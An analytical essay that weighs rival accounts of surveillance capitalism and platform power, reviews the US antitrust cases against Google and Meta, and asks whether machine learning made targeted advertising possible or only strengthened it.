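Meta, which earns almost all its revenue from advertising, fits this description well, and so does Amazon's move into search advertising. But Alphabet and Amazon have also invested enormous sums in renting computers to other companies, a business that hardly needs behavioural data.

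### Capitalism as usual

Morozov argues against Zuboff in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long 2019 essay for The Baffler, which cristobalrn (2021) summarises section by section in *Capitalism's new clothes*. Morozov finds three claims in her book. The modest claim is that Google and Facebook collect data in ways that harm people. The very ambitious one is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, and that its imperatives now override the older ones. Between these is a merely circular claim that surveillance capitalists practise surveillance capitalism because its imperatives require it. Morozov thinks that Zuboff needs evidence for the ambitious claim but keeps offering the circular one instead.

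Zuboff can say that Google bought Nest, a thermostat company, because the extraction imperative drove it to collect data from the home. This explanation is circular if the main evidence for the imperative is that Google makes purchases like this one. She would need separate evidence, for example that companies that collected less data lost customers or investors to companies that collected more.

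Lipartito makes a related criticism of Zuboff's larger history, in which people's growing desire to live as individuals produces businesses that serve it. Lipartito thinks Zuboff assumes that a need will produce a business to meet it, without showing how. Her account is a *functional explanation*, which explains something by its benefits. Such explanations work in biology because natural selection connects the benefit to the cause. Animals with better hearts leave more offspring, so better hearts spread. The philosopher Jon Elster set five conditions for using functional explanations in social science. A practice must have a certain effect, the effect must benefit some group, nobody must have intended it, the group must be unaware that the practice causes it, and the effect must keep the practice going through the group's behaviour.

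Competition could provide the missing connection for data. If companies that collect more data grow and the others shrink, the industry will eventually consist of collectors, even if no manager understands why. There is some evidence of this, since Google ranked advertisements by click rates and outgrew Yahoo, which for years did not. But Meta soon grew again after Apple cut off much of the data it got from other companies' apps. Managers also know that data helps to sell advertising, so Elster's conditions for a functional explanation don't hold, and none is needed. They collect data to make money, as Morozov argues.

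In Morozov's own theory, technology companies, like other companies, seek long-term profits. They try to outgrow their competitors, shift costs onto other people and use their political influence, and they collect data where that helps. He gives the example of Amazon's Kindle e-reader. Amazon uses data from the device to recommend books, which Zuboff would count as improving a service, and to advertise, which she would count as surveillance capitalism. Morozov thinks Amazon does both for the same reason, to sell more and gain market share.

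Morozov's other example is Uber. Its app showed "phantom" cars that were not there, and it lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it. Morozov thinks the investors were paying for a chance to outlast Uber's competitors, and that data was only a means to this. Uber's later results support him. In 2023 it made its first annual operating profit, mostly from its share of what people paid for rides and deliveries. Uber uses a great deal of data about passengers and drivers, but predictions of their behaviour are not its main product.

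### Was the old capitalism any better?

Morozov also accuses Zuboff of treating earlier capitalism too kindly. She writes warmly of the "reciprocities" between Ford's generation of companies and the public, but he says she leaves out race, pollution and what those companies did abroad. He thinks she inherited these omissions from Chandler. Chandler's critics say that big corporations grew because their owners wanted profit and power, and that efficiency was secondary at most.

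A theory in which everything depends on taking behavioural data from consumers affects which harms people notice today, because it makes companies' relationships with workers and other websites look normal. Morozov asks why anyone should worry more about Alexa listening to Amazon's customers than about Amazon's close monitoring of its warehouse workers. He also points out that Google gets value from its engineers and from the millions of websites it indexes without paying them, as well as from its users.

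Morozov even doubts that Zuboff objects to surveillance itself. The kinder capitalism she hoped for in 2002 would also have recorded people's daily lives, to serve them better. He thinks her real complaint is about changing people's behaviour, and asks why she didn't name her concept after that. The question is awkward for Zuboff because the evidence that companies can control behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that they watch it.

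Morozov's explanation is too broad. A bakery also wants long-term profits, but it doesn't record which loaves people look at. Zuboff can explain the difference, because an advertising company earns more if it can predict clicks and a bakery mostly doesn't. Morozov sees it as an advantage that his theory could still apply if companies switched from advertising to cloud computing or artificial intelligence, but a theory that fits any business model doesn't help predict which one a company will choose. We also can't judge whether the current form of capitalism is new from the cruelty of older ones.

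Zuboff's and Morozov's accounts are easiest to reconcile if extraction and prediction are methods of the advertising industry, whose companies seek profit like any others. Zuboff would then have to give up the claim that these methods now govern capitalism as a whole, and Morozov would have to admit that they deserve their own explanation.

### Do users produce surplus value?

"Behavioural surplus" sounds like Marx's "surplus value", but many Marxists insist that it is something else. For Marx, surplus value comes from labour that an employer has bought. Suppose a shoe company pays a worker $100 a day, and she adds $180 a day to the value of the leather and rubber. The surplus value is $80. The company might pay $20 of this to Google for advertising and $15 to the landlord of its shop, and keep $45.

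In this example, Google's $20 comes from the work done in the shoe factory. The woman who searched for a cure for knee pain added no value in Marx's sense, because nobody employed her to search. Her data may have helped Google, rather than a television channel or a billboard company, get the $20. On this view, advertising companies compete for a surplus that other companies' workers produced.

Christian Fuchs, an Austrian media scholar, disagrees. Building on Smythe's idea that audiences work for advertisers, he argues that Facebook users are unpaid workers producing data that the company sells. Since their wage is zero, he says, their exploitation has no upper limit. Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey reply in *Value, Rent, and the Political Economy of Social Media* (2015) that most of what such companies earn is a share of surplus value from elsewhere, and resembles rent.

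Rigi and Prey have the better argument. If using a website were enough to create value, Wikipedia would create a great deal, since people view its pages billions of times a month. But it earns nothing from advertisers because it has nothing to sell them. Facebook profits from its users only when another company is willing to spend part of its income on reaching them.

Most economists reject the labour theory of value on which this whole dispute rests. But they can still ask a version of the same question, which is whether Google's income comes from producing something or from controlling access to something others want.

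### Is the profit a kind of rent?

Google's payments to Apple are a good reason to think that much of the income is rent. A witness for Google disclosed in court in 2023 that Apple receives 36 per cent of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari, the iPhone's browser. Apple gets this money because it decides which search engine appears first on more than a billion phones, not because it predicts which advertisements people will click on.

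Tests of advertising without cookies support the same conclusion. Google Search would lose little, because advertisers would still have to go through Google to reach people searching for shoes. Ordinary websites would lose far more, because they have many competitors and can't charge advertisers much to reach readers the advertisers don't recognise. Rent therefore explains Google Search rather well, while data explains the companies that sell tracking across the rest of the web.

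A theory of rent also covers companies that Zuboff's theory explains poorly. In *The Internet of Landlords* (2020), the geographer Jathan Sadowski compares digital platforms with landlords because they keep ownership of things that people used to buy, then charge people to use them. In 2022, for example, BMW was asking drivers in some countries to pay a monthly fee for heated seats already in the car. BMW could charge this fee because software could switch the heating off, which did not require recording anything about the driver.

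Rent is hard to separate from the reward for making something good. Google's high profits were partly a reward when it launched a better search engine than its competitors had. Twenty years later they look more like rent, because Google pays Apple to make it the default search engine on Apple's devices. But Google still employs thousands of engineers to improve its results, and no set of accounts shows how much of the profit comes from their work rather than from the default setting. Calling all of it rent assumes that none comes from their work.

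### Platform capitalism

Nick Srnicek, a Canadian scholar of the digital economy, gives a more historical explanation in *Platform Capitalism* (2016). He defines a *platform* as a digital infrastructure that lets different groups deal with each other, as Uber connects passengers with drivers. He traces the rise of platforms to a long decline in the profitability of manufacturing since the 1970s. After the 2008 financial crisis, very low interest rates led investors to seek better returns in technology companies.

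Srnicek treats data as a raw material, as Zuboff does, but advertising is only one of his five types of platform. The others rent out computing power, as Amazon's cloud business does; run connected factories; turn products into services, as when airlines pay for jet engines by the hour; or own very little and take a share of the payment for other people's work, as Uber does. This variety gives his theory an advantage over Zuboff's, because it can include Uber and a jet engine manufacturer without claiming that they sell predictions.

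Srnicek's forecasts were less successful. He thought that companies like Uber depended on investors' generosity and would mostly fail or become premium services for the rich. Uber survived, and millions of people with ordinary incomes use it. He also regarded advertising as a precarious source of income, but Google's advertising revenue nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2025. He was right, however, that large platforms would move into each other's businesses. Amazon now sells advertising on a huge scale, and Google sells cloud computing.

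### Has capitalism given way to feudalism?

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism has ended because profits and markets no longer drive the economy. Under feudalism, a lord took part of the peasants' harvest because he controlled the land they worked. Varoufakis says Amazon is in a similar position. Its site looks like a market, but Amazon owns all of it, decides which buyers see which sellers, and charges the sellers to be there.

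He calls the software, data centres and devices that make this possible *cloud capital*, and the income from it *cloud rent*. Sellers on Amazon are "vassal capitalists", who still employ people and make a profit but hand part of it to Amazon, their lord. Ordinary users are "cloud serfs", because their posts, reviews and searches improve the cloud capital without pay. The FTC's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon gives some idea of the amounts, alleging that the company's fees take close to half of what a typical seller on the site earns. Some of this pays for storage and delivery, though, which sellers would have to pay for anyway.

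Morozov had already attacked this way of thinking in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), an essay in New Left Review. He was replying to earlier writing by Varoufakis and others, above all the French economist Cédric Durand, whose book on technofeudalism came out in 2020. He argues that believers in technofeudalism wrongly assume that capitalist companies get rich only by producing efficiently and selling in open markets. In his view, capitalists have also always used force, political favours and unpaid resources when these were cheaper, so a company that makes some of its money by taking things is not evidence that capitalism has ended.

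He also thinks the technology companies are very unlike lazy landlords, because they invest so heavily. In 2024 Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development and $53 billion on buildings and equipment, together 29 per cent of its revenue. A medieval lord had no competitor who might build a better manor and attract all his peasants. Varoufakis doesn't deny the investment, but he says companies build cloud capital to gain power over people rather than to produce goods.

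On the whole, Morozov is more convincing. Sellers on Amazon compete with one another for customers, pay in money and can close their accounts, whereas the law tied serfs to the land. "Feudalism" describes how it feels to depend on a company that can change its terms overnight, but small suppliers to a dominant supermarket or railway have often felt the same way under capitalism.

### What the law contributes

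Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, traces the companies' power to the legal system. Her article *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) reviews Zuboff's book together with Julie Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* (2019). Zuboff often describes Google as moving into lawless territory before governments noticed. Kapczynski replies that the companies relied on law from the beginning. Courts enforce contracts that nobody reads, trade-secret law lets companies hide their data and methods, and a 1996 American statute protects them from most lawsuits over what users post.

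A Supreme Court case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), supports her point. American pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, with the patients' names removed. Data companies turned the records into reports, which drug manufacturers used to decide how to approach each doctor. Vermont banned the use of such records for marketing unless the doctor agreed. The court struck the law down by six votes to three because it restricted speech. The companies therefore had a constitutional right they could use against a state legislature, and did not depend only on an absence of rules.

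American companies would probably use the same argument to challenge a law banning the trade in predictions. Trade secrecy is another obstacle, as FTC staff found when they examined surveillance pricing.

Law can't be the whole explanation, because the same rules on contracts and trade secrets also protect businesses such as bakeries, and they don't explain why advertising companies wanted people's data. New laws don't always change much. In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas is scornful of Europe's 2016 privacy law and California's 2018 one, after which organisations adjusted their newsletter sign-ups and the large companies carried on. This is compatible with Kapczynski's argument, which is about who holds which rights, not how many rules there are.

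### Does monopoly make surveillance possible?

Doctorow starts from a change in American antitrust policy. From the late 1970s, judges and officials increasingly accepted the view of Robert Bork, a conservative legal scholar, that antitrust law should deal mainly with harm to consumers, which in practice usually meant higher prices. A free service has no price to raise, so regulators let Google buy YouTube and the advertising company DoubleClick, and let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. In Doctorow's view, these companies can now spy on people, ignore complaints and lobby against privacy laws because their users have nowhere else to go.

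A simple example shows when this would be true. Suppose a search engine has 100 users and earns $5 a year from each, or $500 in total. If it tracked them, it could earn $6 from each. If nobody leaves, it earns $600. If 10 users object and switch to a competitor, it earns $540, so tracking still pays. If 20 leave, it earns $480, which is less than it earned without tracking. Competition protects users' privacy in this example only if enough of them notice the tracking and have a better alternative.

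Facebook's history roughly follows this pattern, according to the lawyer Dina Srinivasan in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019). Facebook attracted early users away from MySpace partly by promising more privacy. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites, but dropped it after an outcry. In 2014, when MySpace had collapsed and Facebook owned Instagram, Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to choose advertisements, and this time it didn't back down.

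The timing fits Doctorow's theory, but Facebook had also gone public in 2012 and was under pressure to increase its revenue. Beacon was also more embarrassing because it showed people's purchases to their friends, whereas the later tracking was almost invisible. Even a company with several strong competitors might have done the same.

### What the American courts decided

Three American lawsuits have tested whether these companies are monopolies. In each, the government asked for a break-up and didn't get one; trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

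| Case | Trial court's finding | Break-up the government wanted | Remedy | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Illegal monopoly (August 2024) | Sale of the Chrome browser | Limits on exclusive contracts; Google must share some search data with competitors | Both sides have appealed |
| Google advertising technology | Illegal monopolies in two markets (April 2025) | Sale of its ad exchange and its software for publishers | Google must let competitors' products work with its own | Google is appealing |
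| Meta | Not currently a monopoly (November 2025) | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | None | The FTC has appealed |

Doctorow's best evidence comes from the search case. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had about 90 per cent of American searches and had kept competitors out by paying to be the default. His opinion describes a 2020 Google study showing that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. A company in that position can also track people, even if it annoys them, without losing revenue.

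Mehta also found that monopoly and data reinforce each other. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its competitors combined, and collected as much user data in thirteen months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than seventeen years. It used the data to improve its results. Competitors can't catch up because they have too few users to learn from. This is closer to Zuboff's reinvestment cycle than to her behavioural surplus, since the danger comes from data that improves the service.

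Google replies in its appeal that it won by being better, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government objects to the remedy, which still allows Google to share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states want the court to ban payments for default placement. They argue that Google can otherwise use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy the next round of defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

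The advertising technology case concerned the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Google owns AdX, an exchange that auctions the space, and DFP, which publishers use to manage it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two. Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Google also used its control of both to tilt auctions in its favour and overcharge publishers. This is rent in almost the ordinary sense, because Google was taking a charge on other people's trade.

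In September 2026 Brinkema declined to order a sale. According to Montoya, she thought a break-up would be too complicated, noted that the government had not found a buyer, and considered that AI might soon disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Google must follow the new rules for six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. The Department of Justice (2026), which calls the result "substantial relief", says AdX must connect with Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and send bids to competing publisher software. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, which has examined the same conduct, believes only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem.

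Macpherson (2026) of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for open technology markets, argues in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that Google's dominance of advertising technology has harmed people's privacy as well as publishers. She says the ruling lets both harms continue. But the case was about how Google treated publishers and competitors. The court's remedies make it easier for other companies to sell advertising, and would leave most tracking in place even if they worked perfectly.

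The FTC's case against Meta is the hardest for Doctorow's argument. Judge James Boasberg dismissed it because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. Meta says that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 per cent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Most of the rest is the kind of material people could also watch on TikTok. The FTC is asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

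If Boasberg is right, Meta tracks people despite having powerful competitors. TikTok and YouTube track them too. If the FTC is right, Doctorow can still blame monopoly for Meta's behaviour, but he needs another explanation for TikTok's. A group of Facebook users is pursuing a claim very close to his. They allege that Facebook's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026). To win the argument, they would need to show that a Facebook with more competitors would have paid them or taken less data, and no large social network has ever paid its users for data in the ordinary course of business.

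### Competitors that also track people

Data brokers are even harder to explain by monopoly. Hundreds of them compete, and none dominates the trade as Google dominates search, yet they collect some of the most intrusive data there is. In December 2024 the FTC accused a little-known broker, Mobilewalla, of collecting more than 500 million different advertising identifiers, paired with the phones' precise locations, in about two and a half years.

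Mobilewalla got much of its data from *real-time bidding*, the instant auctions for ad space on web pages and in apps. When someone opens a page, an exchange sends a description of the person and the page to many possible buyers so that they can decide what to bid. Losing bidders receive the description too, so adding bidders makes the market more competitive but less private. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept what it learned from auctions it hadn't won. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that the system broadcasts an average American's online activity and location 747 times a day.

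Competition among data brokers doesn't help the people under surveillance, because they are not the customers. Competition usually gives customers what they want, and the brokers' customers are companies that want more data. The people under surveillance also can't leave a broker they have never dealt with, as they could leave a search engine.

Market power can also reduce tracking. Apple could make every iPhone app ask for permission to track people because app developers couldn't realistically leave the iPhone. A phone company with a tiny market share could not have forced Meta to give up billions of dollars' worth of data. Apple may have had selfish reasons, since it also sells advertising, and the French competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025 for how it applied the policy.

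In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a short comment, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) says he thinks Zuboff and Doctorow are both right. He writes that surveillance capitalism is especially unethical and incompatible with a free society, and that tolerating monopolies also does great damage. He doesn't explain how the two arguments fit together, but the evidence suggests that advertising gives a company a reason to collect data whether or not it has competitors, and that monopoly makes it harder for people to refuse, so a bad bargain with one company becomes part of ordinary life.

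Germany's competition authority took this combined view in 2019, when it ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed. It argued that people couldn't freely consent if the alternative was to do without the dominant social network. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that competition authorities may consider breaches of data-protection law when they investigate abuse of market power.

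### Remedies that conflict

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. The table applies them to the woman who searched for a cure for knee pain.

| Remedy | Who favours it | What would change for her | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlaw the trade in predictions of behaviour | Zuboff | Google could not use the record of her search to sell advertisers a chance of her click | Google could remain nearly everyone's search engine |
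| Public or common ownership of platforms and data | Srnicek; Morozov in part | A public body might run the search engine or control its logs | Somebody would still record her searches |
| Change legal rights over data and secrecy | Kapczynski | Regulators or users might see what Google infers about her, and limit it | Advertising could remain the main source of income |
| Break-ups and interoperability | Doctorow | She would have more search engines to choose from | All of them might track her |

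Doctorow wants *interoperability*, which means that competing products can work together, as people with different phone companies can call each other. People could then leave Facebook without losing touch with their friends. He also supports privacy laws, but he thinks monopolies are rich enough to prevent or weaken them. Zuboff, by contrast, sees little point in replacing two large surveillance capitalists with ten smaller ones.

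The most serious conflict is between sharing data and protecting it. In the search case, Mehta ordered Google to give competitors some of its data about how people use search, to help them improve their own results. He required privacy safeguards, but the remedy still works by letting more companies learn from people's searches. A ban on secondary uses of search data, which Zuboff wants, would withhold some of the data competitors are supposed to receive.

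Facebook has already faced this conflict between privacy and competition. It once let outside developers collect information about their users' friends, and Cambridge Analytica's data came from an app with this kind of access. Facebook later restricted that access, which plainly improved privacy. But when the FTC sued Facebook in 2020, it alleged that the company had cut off developers to weaken possible competitors. Objections to the access and to its removal can both be fair, because the same connection lets a new social network import a user's friends and lets a political consultancy copy their data.

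Protecting privacy can also harm competition, as Britain's regulator feared when Google planned to remove cookies from Chrome. A privacy rule that covers only tracking between companies favours those big enough to do all their tracking themselves. A rule that also limited what Google may do with its own records would avoid much of this conflict, and neither Zuboff nor Doctorow would have reason to object to it.

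Public ownership conflicts with Zuboff's remedy in another way. Barcelona began to write contracts requiring suppliers such as Vodafone to hand data about the city and its residents back to the city council, so that the public could benefit from it. This policy treats behavioural data as a resource that the wrong people own, while Zuboff thinks much of it should never exist. It also gives the state more information about its citizens, which many of them would not welcome after Snowden's disclosures.

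A tax on rent would not reduce surveillance, because a company that pays it would have as much reason to collect data as before. The tax may not even reduce the rent. Britain introduced a 2 per cent tax on large digital companies' revenue in 2020, and Google added 2 per cent to the price of advertisements shown there. Google would have found it harder to pass the tax on if good alternatives had been available to advertisers.

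Break-ups and a ban on tracking work together better than most of these combinations, provided the ban applies to every company. If ten search engines could target advertisements only by search words, none could win advertisers by learning more about its users, and they would have to compete on search quality and advertising prices. If governments broke up Google first and left tracking legal, the ten companies would have the same reason to track people as Google has now, and less money to lose if they were caught.

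## Did AI make surveillance capitalism possible, or only strengthen it?

Companies gain from tracking people only if they can turn the records into useful predictions. They do this with *machine learning*, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Machine learning is an *enabling technology* if the business couldn't exist without it, and an *amplifier* if the business would exist anyway but earn less.

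To judge whether AI made surveillance capitalism possible or only strengthened it, we can imagine Google or Facebook with the same users, records and auctions but no machine learning, and ask how much revenue it would lose. The answer also depends on costs. If revenue fell by a fifth, a company that earns $100 and spends $60 would still make a profit, but one that earns $100 and spends $90 would lose money. Machine learning could therefore have only strengthened Google's business while making a less profitable advertising firm's business possible.

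Zuboff's work supports both answers. She calls machine intelligence the new "means of production", and her 2020 chapter describes artificial intelligence as the "computational factories" where companies manufacture predictions. On this account, companies would have nothing to sell without AI. But she insists that surveillance capitalism "is not technology", and wrote in 2019 that the economic orientation is the puppet master and technology the puppet.

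Zuboff's example is Eric Schmidt's 2009 explanation of why Google kept people's search histories. He said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time." She replied that search engines don't need to do this, and that Google kept the histories because it could make money from them.

The two positions are compatible, because an economic logic can direct a technology and still depend on it. Zuboff thinks surveillance capitalism is impossible without digital technology, but that digital technology could easily exist without surveillance capitalism. This is reasonable, but it concerns computers and networks in general, and leaves open whether the companies needed machine learning or could have managed with simpler methods.

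### How software predicts a click

The simplest way to predict clicks on an advertisement is to count how often people have clicked on it so far, but this works badly for new advertisements. If the true click rate is 2 per cent, the chance that the first 50 people will all ignore the advertisement is more than one in three, and a company that only counted clicks would then estimate the rate at zero. Machine learning reduces this problem by using click data from similar searches and advertisements.

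*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google then used for search advertising. The system was based on *logistic regression*, a method statisticians had used for decades. The model's inputs, or *features*, included the search, the advertisement's text and other facts about the advertisement. Each feature has a weight, positive if the feature makes a click more likely and negative if it makes one less likely. The software adds up the weights that apply and converts the total, z, into the probability of a click with the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

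Suppose three weights apply when the woman with the sore knee sees the shoe advertisement. The model starts from −5.0, because most people ignore most advertisements. It adds 0.8 because her search contains "running" and 1.0 because the advertisement is for running shoes. The total is −3.2, which gives a 3.9 per cent chance of a click.

The model then adjusts its weights according to whether she clicks. If she does, the prediction was too low by 96.1 percentage points, and the model raises each of the three weights by a fraction of this error. If the fraction is a tenth, each weight rises by 0.096, and the next prediction for the same search and advertisement is 5.2 per cent. If she doesn't click, each weight falls by only 0.004. A click changes the weights more because clicks are rarer. In a real system, the adjustments shrink as the model sees more examples of a feature.

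Google's version had billions of weights, but used only a few hundred for any one prediction, and it made many billions of predictions a day. In some of its models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of examples. McMahan and colleagues considered a 1 per cent reduction in one of their main error measures large. The features they name describe the search and the advertisement rather than the person, though their list may not be complete.

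Predicting clicks was harder for Facebook, because people scrolling through their friends' posts haven't told it what they want. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a click-prediction system for more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. The system combined logistic regression with *decision trees*, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and performed over 3 per cent better than either method alone. The most useful features described the user's past behaviour or the advertisement's past performance. Facebook therefore needed people's histories much more than Google's search engine did.

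### Could companies have managed without these models?

Search advertising could have become a large business without AI. Yahoo probably earned billions from it while ranking advertisers by their bids alone, so it didn't need to predict clicks. Google ranked advertisements by click rate from 2002, which it could do by counting clicks. *Automatic Historical Feature Generation through Tree-based Method in Ads Prediction* (2020) traces the large-scale use of logistic regression to predict clicks to work published in 2007. Google may well have been using such models for years by then, but Yahoo's revenue suggests that Google would have had a large business without them.

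Zuboff could object that an auction which ignores people's past behaviour isn't surveillance capitalism. If prediction is part of the definition, some method of prediction is necessary, but it could be as simple as dividing clicks by views. In 1989, Fair Isaac was already using statistics to predict who would repay their debts. So in search, machine learning only strengthened surveillance capitalism.

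Facebook depended more on AI. Advertisers could choose an audience by age, place and interests, such as women in their thirties in Leeds who like running, and Facebook could find them in a database. But thousands of advertisers might choose the same woman, and choosing advertisements by their average click rates would tend to show everyone in the audience the same few. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people click much less on untargeted advertisements.

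A less efficient Facebook could probably still have survived. Meta's operating profit in 2025 was about 41 per cent of its revenue, so with the same costs it could have lost a third of its revenue and still made money. It is harder to know whether Facebook would have grown so large, because its early profits paid for its expansion.

### What deep learning added

*Deep learning* uses networks with many layers of calculation, each working on the results of the one before. Engineers using logistic regression had to decide which combinations of features might matter, such as a search for "knee" together with an advertisement for shoes. A deep network can find many of these combinations itself. Google's 2013 click model had only one layer, and McMahan and colleagues say this let them use more data.

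In 2016 Heng-Tze Cheng and colleagues at Google published one of the clearest comparisons of the old and new methods. They randomly assigned visitors to Google's app store to different recommendation models. A model that combined a deep network with the older method produced 3.9 per cent more installations from the store's main page than a carefully tuned version of the older method alone. That gain is valuable to a company of Google's size, but the store already worked with the older method.

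Advertising models have since become much larger. Meta now chooses advertisements in two main stages. In the first, *retrieval*, a system called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand that might suit a person. In the second, *ranking*, other models predict how likely the person is to click or buy, and the auction uses these predictions to choose the winner. Meta also trains a very large model called GEM on people's behaviour across its apps. GEM is too slow to choose each advertisement, so Meta uses it to train the smaller models that do.

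Meta and Google have published several estimates of what their newer systems achieve. A *conversion* is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants.

| System | Period | Gain the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's GEM | Second quarter of 2025 | 5 per cent more conversions on Instagram and 3 per cent more on Facebook's feed |
| Meta's larger GEM, with models that use longer records of behaviour | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.5 per cent more clicks on Facebook advertisements and over 1 per cent more conversions on Instagram |
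| Google's AI Max, which matches advertisements to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords | Announced in May 2025 | Typically 14 per cent more conversions at a similar cost for each |

If advertising revenue rose in proportion to conversions, a gain of 3 to 5 per cent would be worth roughly $6 billion to $10 billion a year to Meta. But Meta was comparing its new models with its previous ones, which already used machine learning, so the figures don't show how much it would lose if it had to go back to counting clicks.

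Conversion figures also don't measure how many of the extra purchases the advertisements caused. Suppose a shop counts 100 purchases by people who saw its advertisements. If a new model shows the advertisements to five more people who were already about to buy, conversions rise by 5 per cent but the shop makes no extra sales. A model that gets better at predicting purchases may do this, because the most likely buyers are often people who would have bought anyway, like eBay's regular customers.

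Some of the figures companies publicise don't measure a gain from AI. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that advertisers were spending more than $60 billion a year through Meta's fully automated AI advertising tools. That figure counts all spending through the tools, and advertisers might have spent most of it with Meta without them.

Machine learning matters more for choosing the posts people see between advertisements. When most of Facebook's feed came from friends, it could show the newest posts first. Researchers tried this order in 2020, and people kept using Facebook, though less. Most of the feed now comes from strangers, so Meta has to choose from an enormous number of posts.

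TikTok has relied on strangers' videos from the start, and no staff of editors could choose a different series of them for each of a billion people. Machine learning is therefore close to essential for TikTok, whereas it only strengthens search advertising.

Better models have a mixed effect on companies' need for data. After Apple restricted tracking, Meta invested heavily in models that could predict more from the data it still had. This weakens Zuboff's claim that companies have to keep extracting more data, since better models can partly replace what was lost. But some of Meta's gains in late 2025 came from giving its models longer records of people's behaviour, so better models can also make old data more valuable.

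### Did advertising make AI possible?

Meredith Whittaker thinks the surveillance business produced modern AI, more than the reverse. She worked at Google for 13 years and is now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a secure messaging app. In an Al Jazeera discussion, *The AI series AI and Surveillance Capitalism Studio B Unscripted* (2024), she argues researchers showed in 2012 that techniques from the late 1980s could do new things with huge amounts of data and computing power. A few large companies had both because they had built their businesses on advertising.

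Whittaker has made this argument in stronger and weaker forms. Belshaw's *AI = surveillance* quotes her as telling a 2023 conference that AI "requires the surveillance business model". In TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*, she says more cautiously that the companies that won in that business had the resources to develop AI and sell it as intelligence. HOLO reports that when she accepted a German prize in 2024, she said the AI craze was "not the result of novel scientific approaches" and called generative AI a way of marketing the "derivatives of mass surveillance".

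Zuboff had made a similar claim in 2020, writing that surveillance capital had built most of the world's largest data centres and computer networks, as well as the most advanced machine intelligence. She also argued that it was draining universities of experts. In 2016, 57 per cent of new American computer science PhDs went into industry, while only 11 per cent took tenure-track university posts.

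The breakthrough of 2012 only partly supports Whittaker. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network that used ideas from the 1980s, but they trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. That same year, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats. The Toronto network had much more influence on the field, although Google hired its inventors the following year.

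The Toronto researchers used 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that academics had assembled from Flickr and other websites. The academics had paid people through an Amazon service to label the pictures. The project therefore depended on commercial websites, some of which made their money from advertising, but not on records of what people searched for or bought.

In 2017, Google researchers introduced the *transformer*, the network design behind ChatGPT and most of its competitors. OpenAI used it for GPT-3, an early large language model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3.

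| Work | Main data | Computers | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto's image network (2012) | Labelled photographs from the web | Two gaming graphics cards | The university and research funders |
| Google's transformer (2017) | Public collections of translated sentences | Eight graphics processors | Google |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | Part of a cluster that Microsoft provided | Microsoft and other backers |
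| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Text from largely undisclosed sources | 2,048 graphics processors | A Chinese hedge fund |

The transformer was a new scientific approach, so Whittaker's remark in her speech goes too far. Her claim about data is also weak for language models. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's copy of the public web. OpenAI did use one behavioural signal, choosing some pages because Reddit users had upvoted posts linking to them. But people had mostly written the text for others to read. Copying a published article is different from tracking its readers, though the writer may reasonably object to a company copying it without permission or payment.

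Her argument about money is stronger. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and supported it through years of heavy losses, including £477 million in 2019. Google and Facebook also gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, software that researchers everywhere used to build neural networks. Advertising paid for much of this work long before it could have made a profit. Without that money, modern AI would probably have arrived later, but the Toronto researchers' success strongly suggests that it would still have arrived.

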